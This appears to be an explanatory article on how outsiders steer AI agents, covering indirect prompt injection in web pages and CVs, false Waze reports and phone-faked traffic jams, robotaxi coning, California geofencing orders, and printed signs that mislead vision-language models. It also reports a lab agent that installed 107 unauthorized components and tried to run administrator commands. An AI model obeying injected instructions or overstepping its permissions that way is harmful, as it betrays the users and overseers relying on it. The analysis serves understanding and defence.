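# How third parties reshape the environment to steer deployed AI agents

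## What does it mean to steer an AI agent from outside?

Steering an AI agent from outside means changing what the agent does by changing its surroundings, without access to its code or authority to give it orders. Town councils do it when they slow traffic on residential streets so that routing apps stop sending drivers down them. Companies do it when they write web pages for AI systems to quote. This is possible because an agent chooses among options it finds in the world, and other people put most of those options there.

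"Agent" here means any AI system that picks actions or answers in pursuit of a goal. Riedl and Desai (2025) use the word more narrowly in *AI Agents and the Law*, for systems that act to change the state of their environment, so a program that books flights qualifies and one that only drafts an itinerary does not. The wider sense suits this subject better. A routing app only suggests turns, and an answer engine (a service that reads web pages and writes one answer from them) only produces text, but people act on these outputs and outsiders try to change them.

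### From observation to choice

An agent works in a loop. It observes something, such as a traffic feed, a price, or a page of search results. It then estimates the quantities relevant to its goal, many of which it cannot observe directly, such as how long a drive will take at five in the afternoon. It scores each option with an objective function, a rule that turns the estimates into a number or a ranking. Then it acts on the best-scoring option, which slightly changes its environment, and the loop starts again.

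The observations in this loop need not come from the agent's owner. In *Stirring the POTs*, Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa (2018) write the process as O = F(U, E), where the outcome O depends on what users enter, U, and what the system picks up from the environment, E. If F and U stay fixed, anyone who can change E in a way that changes O has some control over the outcome. The amount of control depends on the other options. A person who can shift one score by two points will change the choice only when the leading options are within two points of each other. Changing which options are available also gives control, and does so more directly, since an agent cannot choose a closed road or a hotel that has withdrawn its listing.

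### Principals and everyone else

The word "principal" comes from the law of agency, where it means the person on whose behalf, and under whose control, an agent acts. Agency law also covers third parties, the outsiders with whom the agent does business. Riedl and Desai criticize computer science for mostly leaving third parties out and modelling only the agent and whoever sets its goal.

An AI agent normally has up to three principals: the user who gives it a task, the operator who runs it as part of a product, and the developer who trained the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the operator's (OpenAI calls operators "developers"), then the user's. Web pages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. OpenAI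 revised the document in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters.

A third party is anyone who is not a principal of the agent but is affected by it or stands to gain from its choices. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the $450 one because the agent's operator has a deal with that seller. The seller has influenced the purchase, but through a principal, so this is a failure of loyalty by the operator, not steering from outside. Users are not third parties either. Gürses and colleagues discuss Uber drivers who switch off their apps together to trigger higher fares, but these drivers are influencing the system from inside, as its users.

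Many third parties' grievances come from what economists call externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the transaction an agent is optimizing. Bots that book restaurant tables to resell them benefit their operators, while the restaurant absorbs the no-shows and its regular customers pay more. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) formalizes the idea. Let B measure how well everyone affected by a system fares, and let B̂ be the provider's estimate of B. Even a well-meaning provider can only tune the system to B̂. The externality is the difference in B between the resulting system and the one the provider would have built had it known B. For a well-behaved class of functions, this loss grows roughly with the square of the provider's error. B̂ is most likely to leave out people who do not use the system, because the provider may know what its users want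 and nothing about anyone else. *POTs* proposes that those people change the system's inputs themselves, with tools it calls protective optimization technologies.

Other third parties have no grievance at all. They want the sale.

### One hotel, four kinds of steering

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a room near a conference hall. The agent gives each hotel 20 points per star of its average review, then subtracts half a point per euro and 10 points per kilometre from the hall. It has narrowed the choice to two hotels. The Alder costs €120, is 1 km away and has 4.4 stars, so it scores 88 − 60 − 10 = 18. The Birch costs €110 and has 4.0 stars, but its page does not give the distance, so the agent assumes 1.5 km, a typical figure for the district. The Birch therefore scores 80 − 55 − 15 = 10, and the agent books the Alder.

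The Birch would like the booking. It has four kinds of move open to it:

- A **change of fact** alters the world itself. The Birch cuts its price to €90.
- A **true signal** reports the world accurately in a form the agent will notice. The Birch states on its page that it is 0.5 km from the hall, which is so.
- A **false signal** makes the agent believe something untrue. The Birch posts invented reviews and lifts its average to 4.5 stars.
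- An **embedded instruction** is text, placed where an agent will read it, that directs the agent to do something. The Birch hides a line in its page telling agents to choose it.

The table takes each move on its own and assumes that the guess of 1.5 km is correct except where the hotel corrects it.

| What the Birch does | The agent's sum | Score | Score on the true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 − 55 − 15 | 10 | 10 |
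| Cuts the price to €90 | 80 − 45 − 15 | 20 | 20 |
| States its true distance | 80 − 55 − 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Posts invented reviews | 90 − 55 − 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Hides an instruction | 80 − 55 − 15 | 10 | 10 |

The price cut, the honest statement and the forged reviews all bring the Birch to 20, two points ahead of the Alder, and the agent treats them the same. They differ only in the last column, where the traveller gains two points from the cheaper room or the corrected distance but loses eight by following the forged reviews. In the formula, one star is worth as much as €40, so half a star of invented praise raises the Birch's score as much as a €20 discount, which the hotel has to give again every night.

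The hidden line changes none of the three quantities, so the Birch still scores 10 and the Alder still scores 18. If the agent books the Birch anyway, it has followed the instruction on the page instead of judging the hotels.

Real agents built on language models rarely compute a formula like this one. They read the pages and write a recommendation, which makes the bypass much harder to see. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a provider who could write only the content attached to its own product. The provider knew nothing about the user and did not change the public facts about any product. In its content, it embedded directions for the agent, GPT-5 in the main tests, to keep the product in focus, look for reasons in the user's own history and preferences, and offer help with the next step. Compared with neutral content, the directions raised the rate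 at which users approved the product by 77.4 percentage points in one test environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in two others. The users were language models, so the figures are better evidence about agents than about people. The agent's argument could be accurate and relevant throughout, even though the provider had chosen the conclusion it supported.

### Why a web page can act as an order

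Security researchers call an embedded instruction an indirect prompt injection when it tries to override the agent's principals. It is indirect because its author never touches the system and only writes something that the system will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One applicant adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter meant the CV as material to assess, but the model may treat the hidden text as a command.

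The weakness lies in how language models take in text. A model processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all go into the same sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that they also pass through the same layers of processing. Labels can mark where each part came from, but no hard barrier separates them.

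In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), Bruce Schneier recalls a similar problem in the telephone network, which used to carry its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tones could operate it. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Database programmers can likewise mark a piece of input so that the database will never run it as a command. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal line between data and instructions to enforce. OpenAI reports that models trained to rank instructions by the trustworthiness of their source resist injected commands better. This training makes obedience less likely but not impossible, and David C advises developers to limit the damage a misled agent can do instead of counting on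 a fix.

Sometimes outside text steers an agent without an attacker. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes "accidental" injections, in which a model follows directions written for human readers. Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, report a less clear case from a university lab. A researcher forwarded a social media thread about a software tool to an agent for discussion. Within twelve minutes, the agent had installed 107 unauthorized components and tried to run a command with administrator rights. The thread contained no instructions to do this and may not have been the cause. The agent had recommended the same tool six hours earlier, a second agent had told it to stand down, its permissions were very loose, and it took the researcher's "continué" for approval. A single incident is not enough to tell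 how much each factor contributed.

Retrieval matters because text can only affect an agent that reads it. A language model's knowledge stops where its training stopped, so many systems fetch fresh material before they answer. Software turns the question into a search, picks the pages or passages that match best, and adds them to the text the model works from. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) calls this step the bottleneck of indirect prompt injection, since a planted instruction is harmless until an ordinary query retrieves it. Honest steering faces the same bottleneck. However clearly the Birch states its distance, the score stays at 10 if the agent's search returns only a booking site's summary without that figure. Businesses now deliberately work to get their content retrieved, a practice called generative engine optimization.

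### Third party or attacker?

People disagree about what separates a third party from an attacker, and they often argue about method. The party's identity doesn't settle the question, because the Birch is the same hotel in every row of the table.

Wang and colleagues call their provider an "attacker" throughout, although it is an ordinary seller describing its own product. They argue that permission to publish content about a product does not include authority to direct somebody else's agent. The same distinction applies to job applicants. Kulynych and colleagues classify software that helps people edit their CVs to get past automated screening as a protective technology, and as a possible remedy for biased hiring. The applicant in David C's example also wants an interview, but is an attacker because they hide a command in the CV.

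Gürses and colleagues defend residents who have reported false road closures to keep routing apps from sending traffic down their streets. They accept that this tactic amounts to adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a system go wrong. But they argue that optimization systems don't aim to produce knowledge, so a false report is less a lie than feedback about harm that the company has ignored. This is hard to reconcile with the position of a driver, who takes a closure on the map as a fact about the road. Gürses and colleagues do concede that such tactics can create new burdens for other people.

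Method does not decide every case either. Under OpenAI's rules, a coding agent should follow relevant directions in the README file of a project the user has asked it to work on, even though a stranger may have written them. Those are embedded instructions, but the user would usually want the agent to follow them. Cuadros and Maiga use intent to separate their incident from an injection, but an agent reading a page has little evidence of what the author meant.

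Whether a resident, a seller or a programmer is doing the steering, we still need to ask when it is legitimate and what the agent should do about it.

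## How do towns and residents turn routing apps away?

A routing app sends drivers down a residential street when it estimates that the trip will be quicker that way. Over the past decade, towns and residents have tried to prevent this by changing the road itself, with stop signs and turn bans. They have also tried to change the app's estimate by sending it information, such as a city's official closure notice or a resident's report of a made-up crash.

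### How through traffic reaches side streets

Apps such as Google Maps and Waze estimate the current travel time on each stretch of road using data from the phones of people driving with the app open and, in Waze's case, drivers' reports of crashes and closures. The app adds up the times along the possible routes and recommends a quick one. When a highway becomes congested, its travel times rise, and eventually the app recommends a route through the nearest town instead.

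A single driver who takes a shortcut bothers nobody, but a routing app that can find the shortcut has enough users to fill it. This is because live traffic estimates based on users' phones need a very large number of users, as *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) explains.

The drivers don't necessarily gain much either. In a 2021 report for the Safe Routes Partnership, an American non-profit, Johnson, Lieberman and colleagues describe researcher Alex Bayen's simulation of a highway crash. When 20% of drivers used navigation apps, the total time all drivers spent in traffic went up. Cars leaving the highway queued on the exit ramps, and the queues spread back onto the highway. Each driver still had a reason to follow the app's advice, since one car staying on the highway would not have cleared the jam.

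Through traffic also harms people the app doesn't consider when it chooses routes. It brings noise, fumes and jams to residents, adds danger outside schools, can delay access to hospitals, and wears out roads that the local authority has to repair. In Los Gatos, California, the community reported that app-guided traffic had blocked the only evacuation route during a wildfire. Johnson, Lieberman and colleagues worry most about poorer neighbourhoods. In the United States, 49% of low-income areas have a sidewalk on at least one side of the street, compared with almost 90% of high-income areas, so extra cars in low-income areas are more dangerous to people on foot.

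Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas (2026), in *Who Breathes the Detour?*, describe a current case in the Swiss canton of Uri, where the A2 motorway narrows to the Gotthard tunnel. When a queue forms, navigation systems send transit traffic onto the cantonal road through the valley's villages, where it blocks local buses, deliveries and emergency vehicles. In February 2023, the cantonal government received a petition for protection signed by more than 3,000 people. The canton has since closed ramps at key motorway entrances and reduced speeds on the A2. Closing the entrances makes the detour less useful because drivers who leave the motorway can't easily get back on. Zeiter and colleagues object that these measures address the diversion but not the polluted air that villagers breathe.

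### Choosing which streets to slow

The most obvious remedy is to slow the shortcut with speed bumps, stop signs or longer red lights. These also delay residents, so a town has good reason to slow as few streets as it can. Kulynych and colleagues treated the choice of which streets to slow as a mathematical problem.

Kulynych and colleagues model a town as a graph. Its points are junctions, and the road from junction x to junction y is an arrow with a travel time t(x, y). Drivers passing through town leave the highway at a and rejoin it at b, while staying on the highway from a to b takes time t\*. Waze does not publish its algorithm, so the researchers assume that it sends drivers through town whenever some path from a to b takes less than t\*.

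For each segment of road, the town chooses μ = 1 to slow it or μ = 0 to leave it alone. Slowing a segment adds a time Δt and has a cost c, for which they use the segment's length. The town's task is to

minimize Σ c(x, y) · μ(x, y)

such that Σ [t(x, y) + μ(x, y) · Δt(x, y)] ≥ t\* for every path from a to b.

The first sum is over all the segments in town, and the second is over the segments of one path. The town slows the smallest total length of street that will make every route through town take at least as long as the highway. Mathematicians call this problem shortest-path network interdiction.

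A town with three roads is a small enough example to solve by hand. Main Street (3 minutes, 1.5 km) runs from the highway exit to the market square. From the square, drivers can get back to the highway by Church Road (2 minutes, 0.8 km) or Mill Lane (3 minutes, 1 km). The town can choose whether to make each road take 50% longer, which gives it eight possible plans.

| Roads slowed | Minutes via Church Road | Minutes via Mill Lane | Quickest way through | Length slowed | Added time on an average local trip |
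|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 km | 0% |
| Church | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.8 km | 20% |
| Mill | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 1.0 km | 0% |
| Main | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 km | 30% |
| Church, Mill | 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 1.8 km | 20% |
| Main, Church | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.3 km | 50% |
| Main, Mill | 6.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 km | 30% |
| All three | 7.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 3.3 km | 50% |

Suppose a jam raises the highway time to 6 minutes. The town then needs the quickest way through to take at least 6 minutes, and the cheapest plan that achieves this is to slow Church Road alone. Slowing only Mill Lane would not help, because through drivers would keep using Church Road. If the highway time rises to 6.5 minutes, slowing both of those roads is not enough, and the best plan is to slow Main Street instead, which every through driver has to use. At 7.5 minutes, the town must slow both Main Street and Church Road. No plan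 works beyond 7.5 minutes, because the quickest way through normally takes 5 minutes and no road can be made to take more than 50% longer.

The last column averages the quickest times for the three trips a resident can make here: exit to square, square to highway, and all the way across town. Kulynych and colleagues apply the same measure to real towns, averaging over every pair of points. Their formula minimizes the length of road altered, not the residents' delay, which they calculate afterwards.

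A real town with a few hundred road segments has more possible plans than a computer could check. Kulynych and colleagues instead give each junction a number representing the shortest time to reach it from a. Along any segment, this number may rise by no more than the segment's travel time, including any slowing, and at b it must be at least t\*. This replaces a condition for every path with one for every segment, which standard optimization software can handle.

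### What the model found in three towns

Kulynych and colleagues tried this on maps of three towns that had complained about Waze, estimating travel times from the length and type of each road and from Google Maps. Leonia, New Jersey, which is near a bridge into New York, has 251 junctions and 661 road segments in their graph. Driving across the town takes 4 minutes, so the app starts sending drivers through it when highway traffic slows to about 31 mph. If the town can make segments take up to 25% longer to drive, it can prevent this until highway traffic slows to 26 mph. If it can make them take up to 75% longer, that speed drops to 19 mph.

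Lieusaint, France, has 645 junctions and 1,248 road segments. Waze would start sending drivers through the town when highway traffic slows to 16 mph and the highway trip takes 7 minutes. Adding up to 75% to the travel time on town segments keeps drivers out until highway traffic drops below 10 mph and the trip takes 12 minutes. As in the three-road town, the 75% limit caps the delay, since 7 × 1.75 is just over 12. Fremont, California, has 9,215 junctions and 19,313 segments. Crossing it normally takes 8.5 minutes, and one plan still keeps drivers out when the highway trip takes 15.25 minutes.

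These are drastic changes to a town. On a street where cars average 25 mph, a 75% increase in travel time slows them to about 14 mph. The 75% plans delay residents' own trips much more than milder plans do, and people in Lieusaint lose more time than people in the much smaller Leonia.

Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that the cars may go through the next town instead, which would move the harm there. They also acknowledge that once highway traffic stops altogether, any street where traffic still moves is quicker, however many speed bumps it has.

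The assumption about when an app leaves the highway may also be too simple. ABC7 News reported in *Navigating through the politics of Fremont traffic* that Google told Fremont its app would not send drivers onto city streets to save less than five minutes. If Waze followed the same rule, it would send nobody through Leonia's 4-minute shortcut until the highway took 9 minutes, at roughly 14 mph, and the town might not need to slow anything. But ABC7 had also watched Google Maps send commuters through the middle of Fremont to save three minutes. *Beautiful…but at What Cost?* (Johnson, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) audited routes in four cities and found signs that Google Maps favours simpler routes with more highway driving over faster ones. That fits a threshold, though not necessarily one of five minutes.

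### What happened on the streets of Fremont

Fremont also tried countermeasures on real roads. The city lies between Silicon Valley's jobs and cheaper housing over the hills, and it estimated that about 40% of the cars on one stretch of Mission Boulevard were passing through. It banned certain turns at peak hours in four neighbourhoods, put stop signs at three places on a popular cut-through road, and lengthened red lights. Before police began ticketing drivers, electronic signs read "Don't Trust Your Apps", according to KSL's *Car navigation tech brings new twists and turns to driving*.

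*Taming Traffic in Fremont*, a City of Fremont newsletter from about 2017, reports that the turn bans eliminated 70% to 90% of cut-through traffic, based on follow-up studies. Waze also dropped the cut-through routes from its directions. A turn ban removes a path instead of adding time to it, as the slowing in the model does, which may help explain the large effect.

The newsletter also reports a 33% fall in congestion across a wider area, but this figure is harder to interpret. Signals controlling entry to the freeway had started operating in December 2016, and that winter's record rain closed other commuter routes and pushed their traffic into the city. If the earlier measurements date from that winter, congestion would have fallen somewhat anyway as the weather improved in spring. The newsletter reports no comparison with similar streets that the city left unchanged.

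The traffic did not always go back to the freeway. After Fremont banned one left turn, the apps directed drivers straight on into another neighbourhood, Noe Veloso of the city's public works department told ABC7 News in *City of Fremont says traffic apps cluttering side streets*. In simulations by Johnson, Henderson and colleagues, routing software that had to avoid banned areas moved traffic both to highways and to nearby main roads. A town would count the move to highways as a success, but more traffic on nearby main roads may only bring new complaints.

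### Closing streets to outsiders

Fremont banned turns, but Leonia, New Jersey, went further. In January 2018, it barred non-residents from most of its streets during rush hours, with a penalty of $200 or up to 15 days in jail. WNYC reported in *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) that the police chief blamed apps for steering thousands of cars a day into the borough, which had only 18 officers to deal with them.

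The borough's attorney told News 12 New Jersey that officers had not enforced the ban since January. But Waze and other apps were showing the streets as off-limits to non-locals, so the rule could change a driver's route without anyone writing a ticket.

Jacqueline Rosa, a commuter who drove through Leonia every day, sued the borough that month, and the state's transportation department later joined the case. *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018) explains that the court declared the ordinances void that August because New Jersey requires state approval for any local traffic rule that affects a state road, and Leonia had never asked for it. Leonia has one such road, Grand Avenue, and barring drivers from turning off it causes traffic problems there. The judge told the borough to take down its signs and to notify Waze and the other apps, according to CBS News. The apps would have kept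 applying the void restrictions until somebody corrected their maps.

Leonia tried again in September 2018 with new ordinances, one covering about 32 streets and another about 23, for nine hours of the day. The state's transportation commissioner rejected them without examining the traffic evidence, saying that towns had no power to create "no through" streets. In March 2020, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey overturned that decision in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17*. The court held that the commissioner had to review the borough's evidence before deciding, but it left the outcome to her.

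After a review, the commissioner refused again. The same court upheld the second refusal in April 2022, in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). Leonia had relied heavily on a traffic report from 1998, long before Waze existed, and had not supplied the engineer's certification that state law requires. The commissioner also found that the restrictions would create new traffic problems and hazards.

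Her most awkward finding for the borough was that the state's traffic counts did not link Leonia's rush-hour problems to drivers leaving the highways and cutting through to the bridge. This is hard to reconcile with the police chief's account, and it weakens the simulation by Kulynych and colleagues, which assumes that Waze had crowded the town. The counts do not settle the question, since they came from the department that had fought the ban, and the court asked only whether the decision was reasonable. Leonia cited three years of traffic counts in its support but did not persuade the judges.

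The case was decided under New Jersey's traffic law and does not show that closures fail everywhere. *Cities Seeking New Weapons in the Battle Against Waze-Induced Traffic* (Brasuell, 2017) reports that Los Altos Hills, California, had an easier time. The town first asked Waze to remove three roads from its map, which Waze does not do on request. It then put up "No Thru Traffic" signs where the roads crossed the city limit, and Waze complied. Even in New Jersey, slowing a street is legally simpler than closing it. The transportation department argued in the Rosa case that a town can change speed limits without state approval if the change doesn't affect a state road.

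### False reports and fake traffic

Residents who can't pass an ordinance have sometimes sent false reports to the app instead. In 2016, nearby street repairs were sending a stream of cars past Timothy Connor's home in Takoma Park, Maryland. Every rush hour, he used Waze to report a nonexistent wreck, speed trap or other blockage on his street. Waze eventually caught on and stopped registering his reports. *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods* (Brasuell, 2016) summarizes the story from *The Washington Post* and adds that Waze was suspending users it suspected of tampering with the map.

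Waze's current rules, described on its help page *Report road closures*, make it difficult for one person to mislead other drivers with a false report. A closure report immediately changes the route of the person who sends it, but it appears on the map for others only after more users report the same closure. The closure disappears once users start driving along the road again. For other kinds of report, anyone who finds nothing there can tap a button that shortens how long the report stays up.

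A group of neighbours could supply the extra reports. They would still have to keep every Waze user off the street, including themselves, because each car is evidence that the road is open. Any false report about a road has this weakness if people can go and check. But drivers who believe a false closure stay away, so they never disprove it.

Waze also penalizes people who report too often and advises users to send no more than about one report a minute. An account flagged for excessive reporting cannot report for 24 hours the first time, 7 days the second and 30 days the third. Reports carry the sender's username, so neighbours who object to the tactic can see who is using it.

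Even someone who succeeds in fooling a routing app has to do it again every rush hour, whereas a speed bump needs no further attention. Lying was cheaper for the Birch hotel than offering a real discount, but on a road, lying can take more work than making a real change.

Residents can also fake traffic without using the app's reporting system. Apps estimate speeds from the movement of phones, so a cluster of slow phones looks like a jam. In *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart of 99 phones through the city, and Google Maps turned the streets from green to red. This was an art performance, so it doesn't show how many drivers chose another road. Kulynych and colleagues list a related possibility for residents who want to keep Waze out of a town, a technique from security research in which software imitates many separate devices.

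Faked movement is harder for an app to deal with than a false report. Waze checks reported closures against its users' movement, but here the movement data is itself false. Drivers get a worse route because of a jam that doesn't exist.

### Telling the app officially

Public authorities can legitimately add information to the same map. Waze lets approved partners mark closures in its map editor or send them through an automatic data feed, and these closures appear within one to four minutes. Closures sent by email can take up to two business days. Partners can also enter restrictions that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, such as closing the street outside a school at recess. They can't enter single-lane closures, because the system handles only whole roads.

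Waze can override an official closure report. It reopens a road when the closure's stated end time has passed or the partner says the road is open, but also when its software detects significant driving there. If a town declares a street closed but never enforces the closure, Waze may therefore reopen it. Leonia lost in court before this could happen, so its case doesn't show how long Waze would have kept streets closed if drivers had ignored the ban.

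Fremont banned turns and also joined Waze's free partner programme. The city says that Waze removed the cut-through routes after the bans took effect, so the partnership alone may not have been enough. The pattern was clearer in Los Altos Hills, where Waze refused to help before the signs went up and cooperated afterwards.

Southern Shores, a beach town in North Carolina, reached a similar arrangement after physical measures failed. It had tried locals-only signs, temporary barricades and speed bumps, but blocking one street made congestion worse on another, and the barricades led to confrontations. The town then passed a "No Through Traffic" resolution for the summer, from Memorial Day in late May to Labor Day in early September. Its mayor met Waze employees, who agreed to avoid routing traffic through the local streets, according to The Drive's *Communities Are Telling Waze To Stop Sending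 Traffic Through Them*. The article was published in about 2023, before anyone could measure the effect. According to the article, some of the traffic would probably continue because people post the same shortcuts online for tourists.

A town that reaches an agreement with one company still has to deal with the others. Johnson, Lieberman and colleagues note that navigation providers don't pool their data and that few cities have working partnerships with them. Fremont tried for months to reach Google before getting a reply. Planners who can't get information from a company often type trips into its app at different times of day to see which streets it suggests.

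The quality of this connection matters more in emergencies. During the 2017 Skirball fire in Los Angeles, apps sent some drivers who were trying to get around the fire into neighbourhoods under evacuation orders. If an official has time to enter a closure, and it reaches the map in four minutes, it could prevent this for drivers using Waze, but a closure that arrives by email two days later would be too late.

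## How are driverless cars steered by cones, signs and official orders?

A driverless car acts on what its sensors detect, with nobody at the wheel to overrule it, so an object in the street can change what it does. A routing app only gives advice, which a driver may ignore if the street is visibly open. Residents who wanted to mislead Waze needed an account and other users to confirm their report, but anyone with a traffic cone can stop a robotaxi. However, the cone affects only the cars that encounter it, while a false closure on a map can divert drivers all over town.

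### Cones as protest

In 2023, an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the hoods of robotaxis run by Waymo and General Motors' Cruise. Each car stayed still until someone removed the cone. There were dozens of these incidents over a few months, according to an NPR story carried by LAist. Fortune (2023) reported that the group promoted a "Week of Cone" that July, before a state utilities commission vote on robotaxis.

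The activists objected to companies using the city as a testing ground, and they had catalogued hundreds of blunders and near misses by cars without cones on them. They also wanted attention. One organizer told NPR, in a story published by KQED, that a cone disabling a car with billions of dollars behind it was "a funny image." Such a protest can succeed as publicity even if it stops very few cars.

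Cruise told Fortune that the cones had little effect on its fleet but that blocking cars could cause congestion. Waymo said it would report interference to law enforcement, according to Mission Local. Mission Local asked the police whether coning was a crime but had no answer by the time it published. The activists weren't sure whether it was legal. The city's transit agency declined to endorse anything that might leave more robotaxis disabled in the street, where they can hold up buses and emergency crews. It had already been complaining about robotaxis that stopped without being coned.

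A cone on the hood of a driverless car is partly a real change to the car's surroundings and partly a false signal, because there is no roadwork or crash for it to mark. A human driver would get out and take it off, but the car can't, so it may need help even if its software recognizes the prank.

### Blocking cars at the charging lots

Waymo opened two charging lots on Broadway in Santa Monica, California, in January 2025, according to Palisades News' *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints*. The lots ran day and night beside apartment buildings, and by some estimates 200 cars an hour went in and out. Neighbours complained about the noise, lights and traffic. Cones appeared in the alleys leading to the lots, and the Santa Monica Daily Press reported that they confused the cars and forced them to stop. Residents also blocked the way with their own cars or by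 standing in it. Neighbours called this "stacking the Waymos" because each stopped robotaxi held up the ones behind it.

Waymo and the residents both called the police at various times. The Independent reported that no one had been arrested and that Waymo had failed to get a temporary restraining order against one resident who repeatedly blocked its cars.

Stacking probably made some of the neighbours' problems worse, because it puts more stopped cars in the alley. One resident told Fox 11 Los Angeles that when several Waymos stopped there, the motors, beeping and workers' voices woke her son. Stacking also gave Waymo an argument in court, where the company blamed it for a significant part of the noise and congestion. According to The Samohi, a student newspaper, Waymo pointed to a group chat called the "stacking committee," but there was reliable proof against only one of its members.

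In November 2025, the city demanded that Waymo close the lots from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., and Waymo sued to prevent this. The company said it had already hired more staff, made the cars quieter and put up barriers against noise and light. On July 27, 2026, a Los Angeles County court ordered Waymo to stop operating the lots during those hours until the case goes to trial (City of Santa Monica, *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations*, 2026). The order binds Waymo, one of the cars' principals, so it applies every night without anyone having to be there in person.

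### Orders to a whole fleet

Police and firefighters also need to keep robotaxis out of some places. A 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 1777, lets them order driverless cars to leave or avoid a location in an emergency by sending an "emergency geofencing message." Geofencing means setting a boundary on a map that restricts where a vehicle can go. The duty to comply took effect on July 1, 2026.

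The law, as published by FindLaw, lets "emergency response officials," including police officers, dispatchers and other first responders, send these messages. They can identify the place by address, intersection or coordinates, and they must say how long the restriction will last, though they can extend it. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

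The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted that April, describes a stricter rule: cars inside the zone must leave, no others may enter, and a company whose cars break the restriction may have its permit limited or suspended. But the department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department had narrowed its draft definition of an "avoidance area" to center on the company's duty to issue the direction, because commenters thought the draft required more than the law did.

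Officials also have to arrange in advance to send geofencing messages. Once they tell a company that they want to, it has 30 business days, about six weeks, to give them the information they need. A fire chief who hasn't arranged this before a fire can't rely on geofencing, but can still telephone. The law requires companies to answer an emergency line within 30 seconds and to have a remote operator who can immobilize a car or have it moved. An advantage of the setup period is that it gives the company a chance to find out who will be sending the messages.

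The duty applies only in emergencies, which the law defines as sudden, unexpected occurrences that demand immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. Nightly noise at a charging lot and ordinary rush-hour traffic would not qualify, and a planned celebration is a doubtful case. On July 4, 2026, three days after the duty took effect, Waymo cars caused what KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* calls a "traffic meltdown" in San Francisco. Several ran out of battery in the holiday traffic and had to be towed. Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill that would give officials across the country a geofencing process. Waymo said it supported standard procedures for working with first responders.

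### When cars miss a real closure

A geofencing order reaches the car through its operator, but road crews and patrol officers usually rely on the car to notice them, and it doesn't always respond properly. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

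On November 11, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. A department spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 closure. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on city streets.

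Waymo's record makes it hard to accept the company's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents." Its cars had driven into work zones on May 18. Restrictions and corrective steps followed, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the November incidents came after them. In June, Waymo filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. The company also points to an 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. That figure is an average over all its driverless miles, so it could be accurate even if the cars do badly on the rare stretches with road crews.

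The state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. It has given no date for lifting it. Making the cars more responsive to signs of roadwork might satisfy the state but could also make them easier to stop with a stray cone.

### Signs that mislead vision-language models

Some experimental vehicles and robots use vision-language models, which take in images and text and can describe a scene or choose an action. Because these models can read, a printed sign can serve as an embedded instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL. It assumed an attacker who could place a sign in the camera's view but could not touch the vehicle or its software.

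The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model made the choice the attacker wanted. The first three tasks used images that the researchers had not used to design the signs. In the last two, a small robot vehicle faced an obstacle and should have stopped.

| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone picks an unsafe roof to land on | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
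| Drone takes the wrong car for a police car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Car takes an unsafe action in a street scene | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot vehicle proceeds, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot vehicle proceeds, sign to one side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

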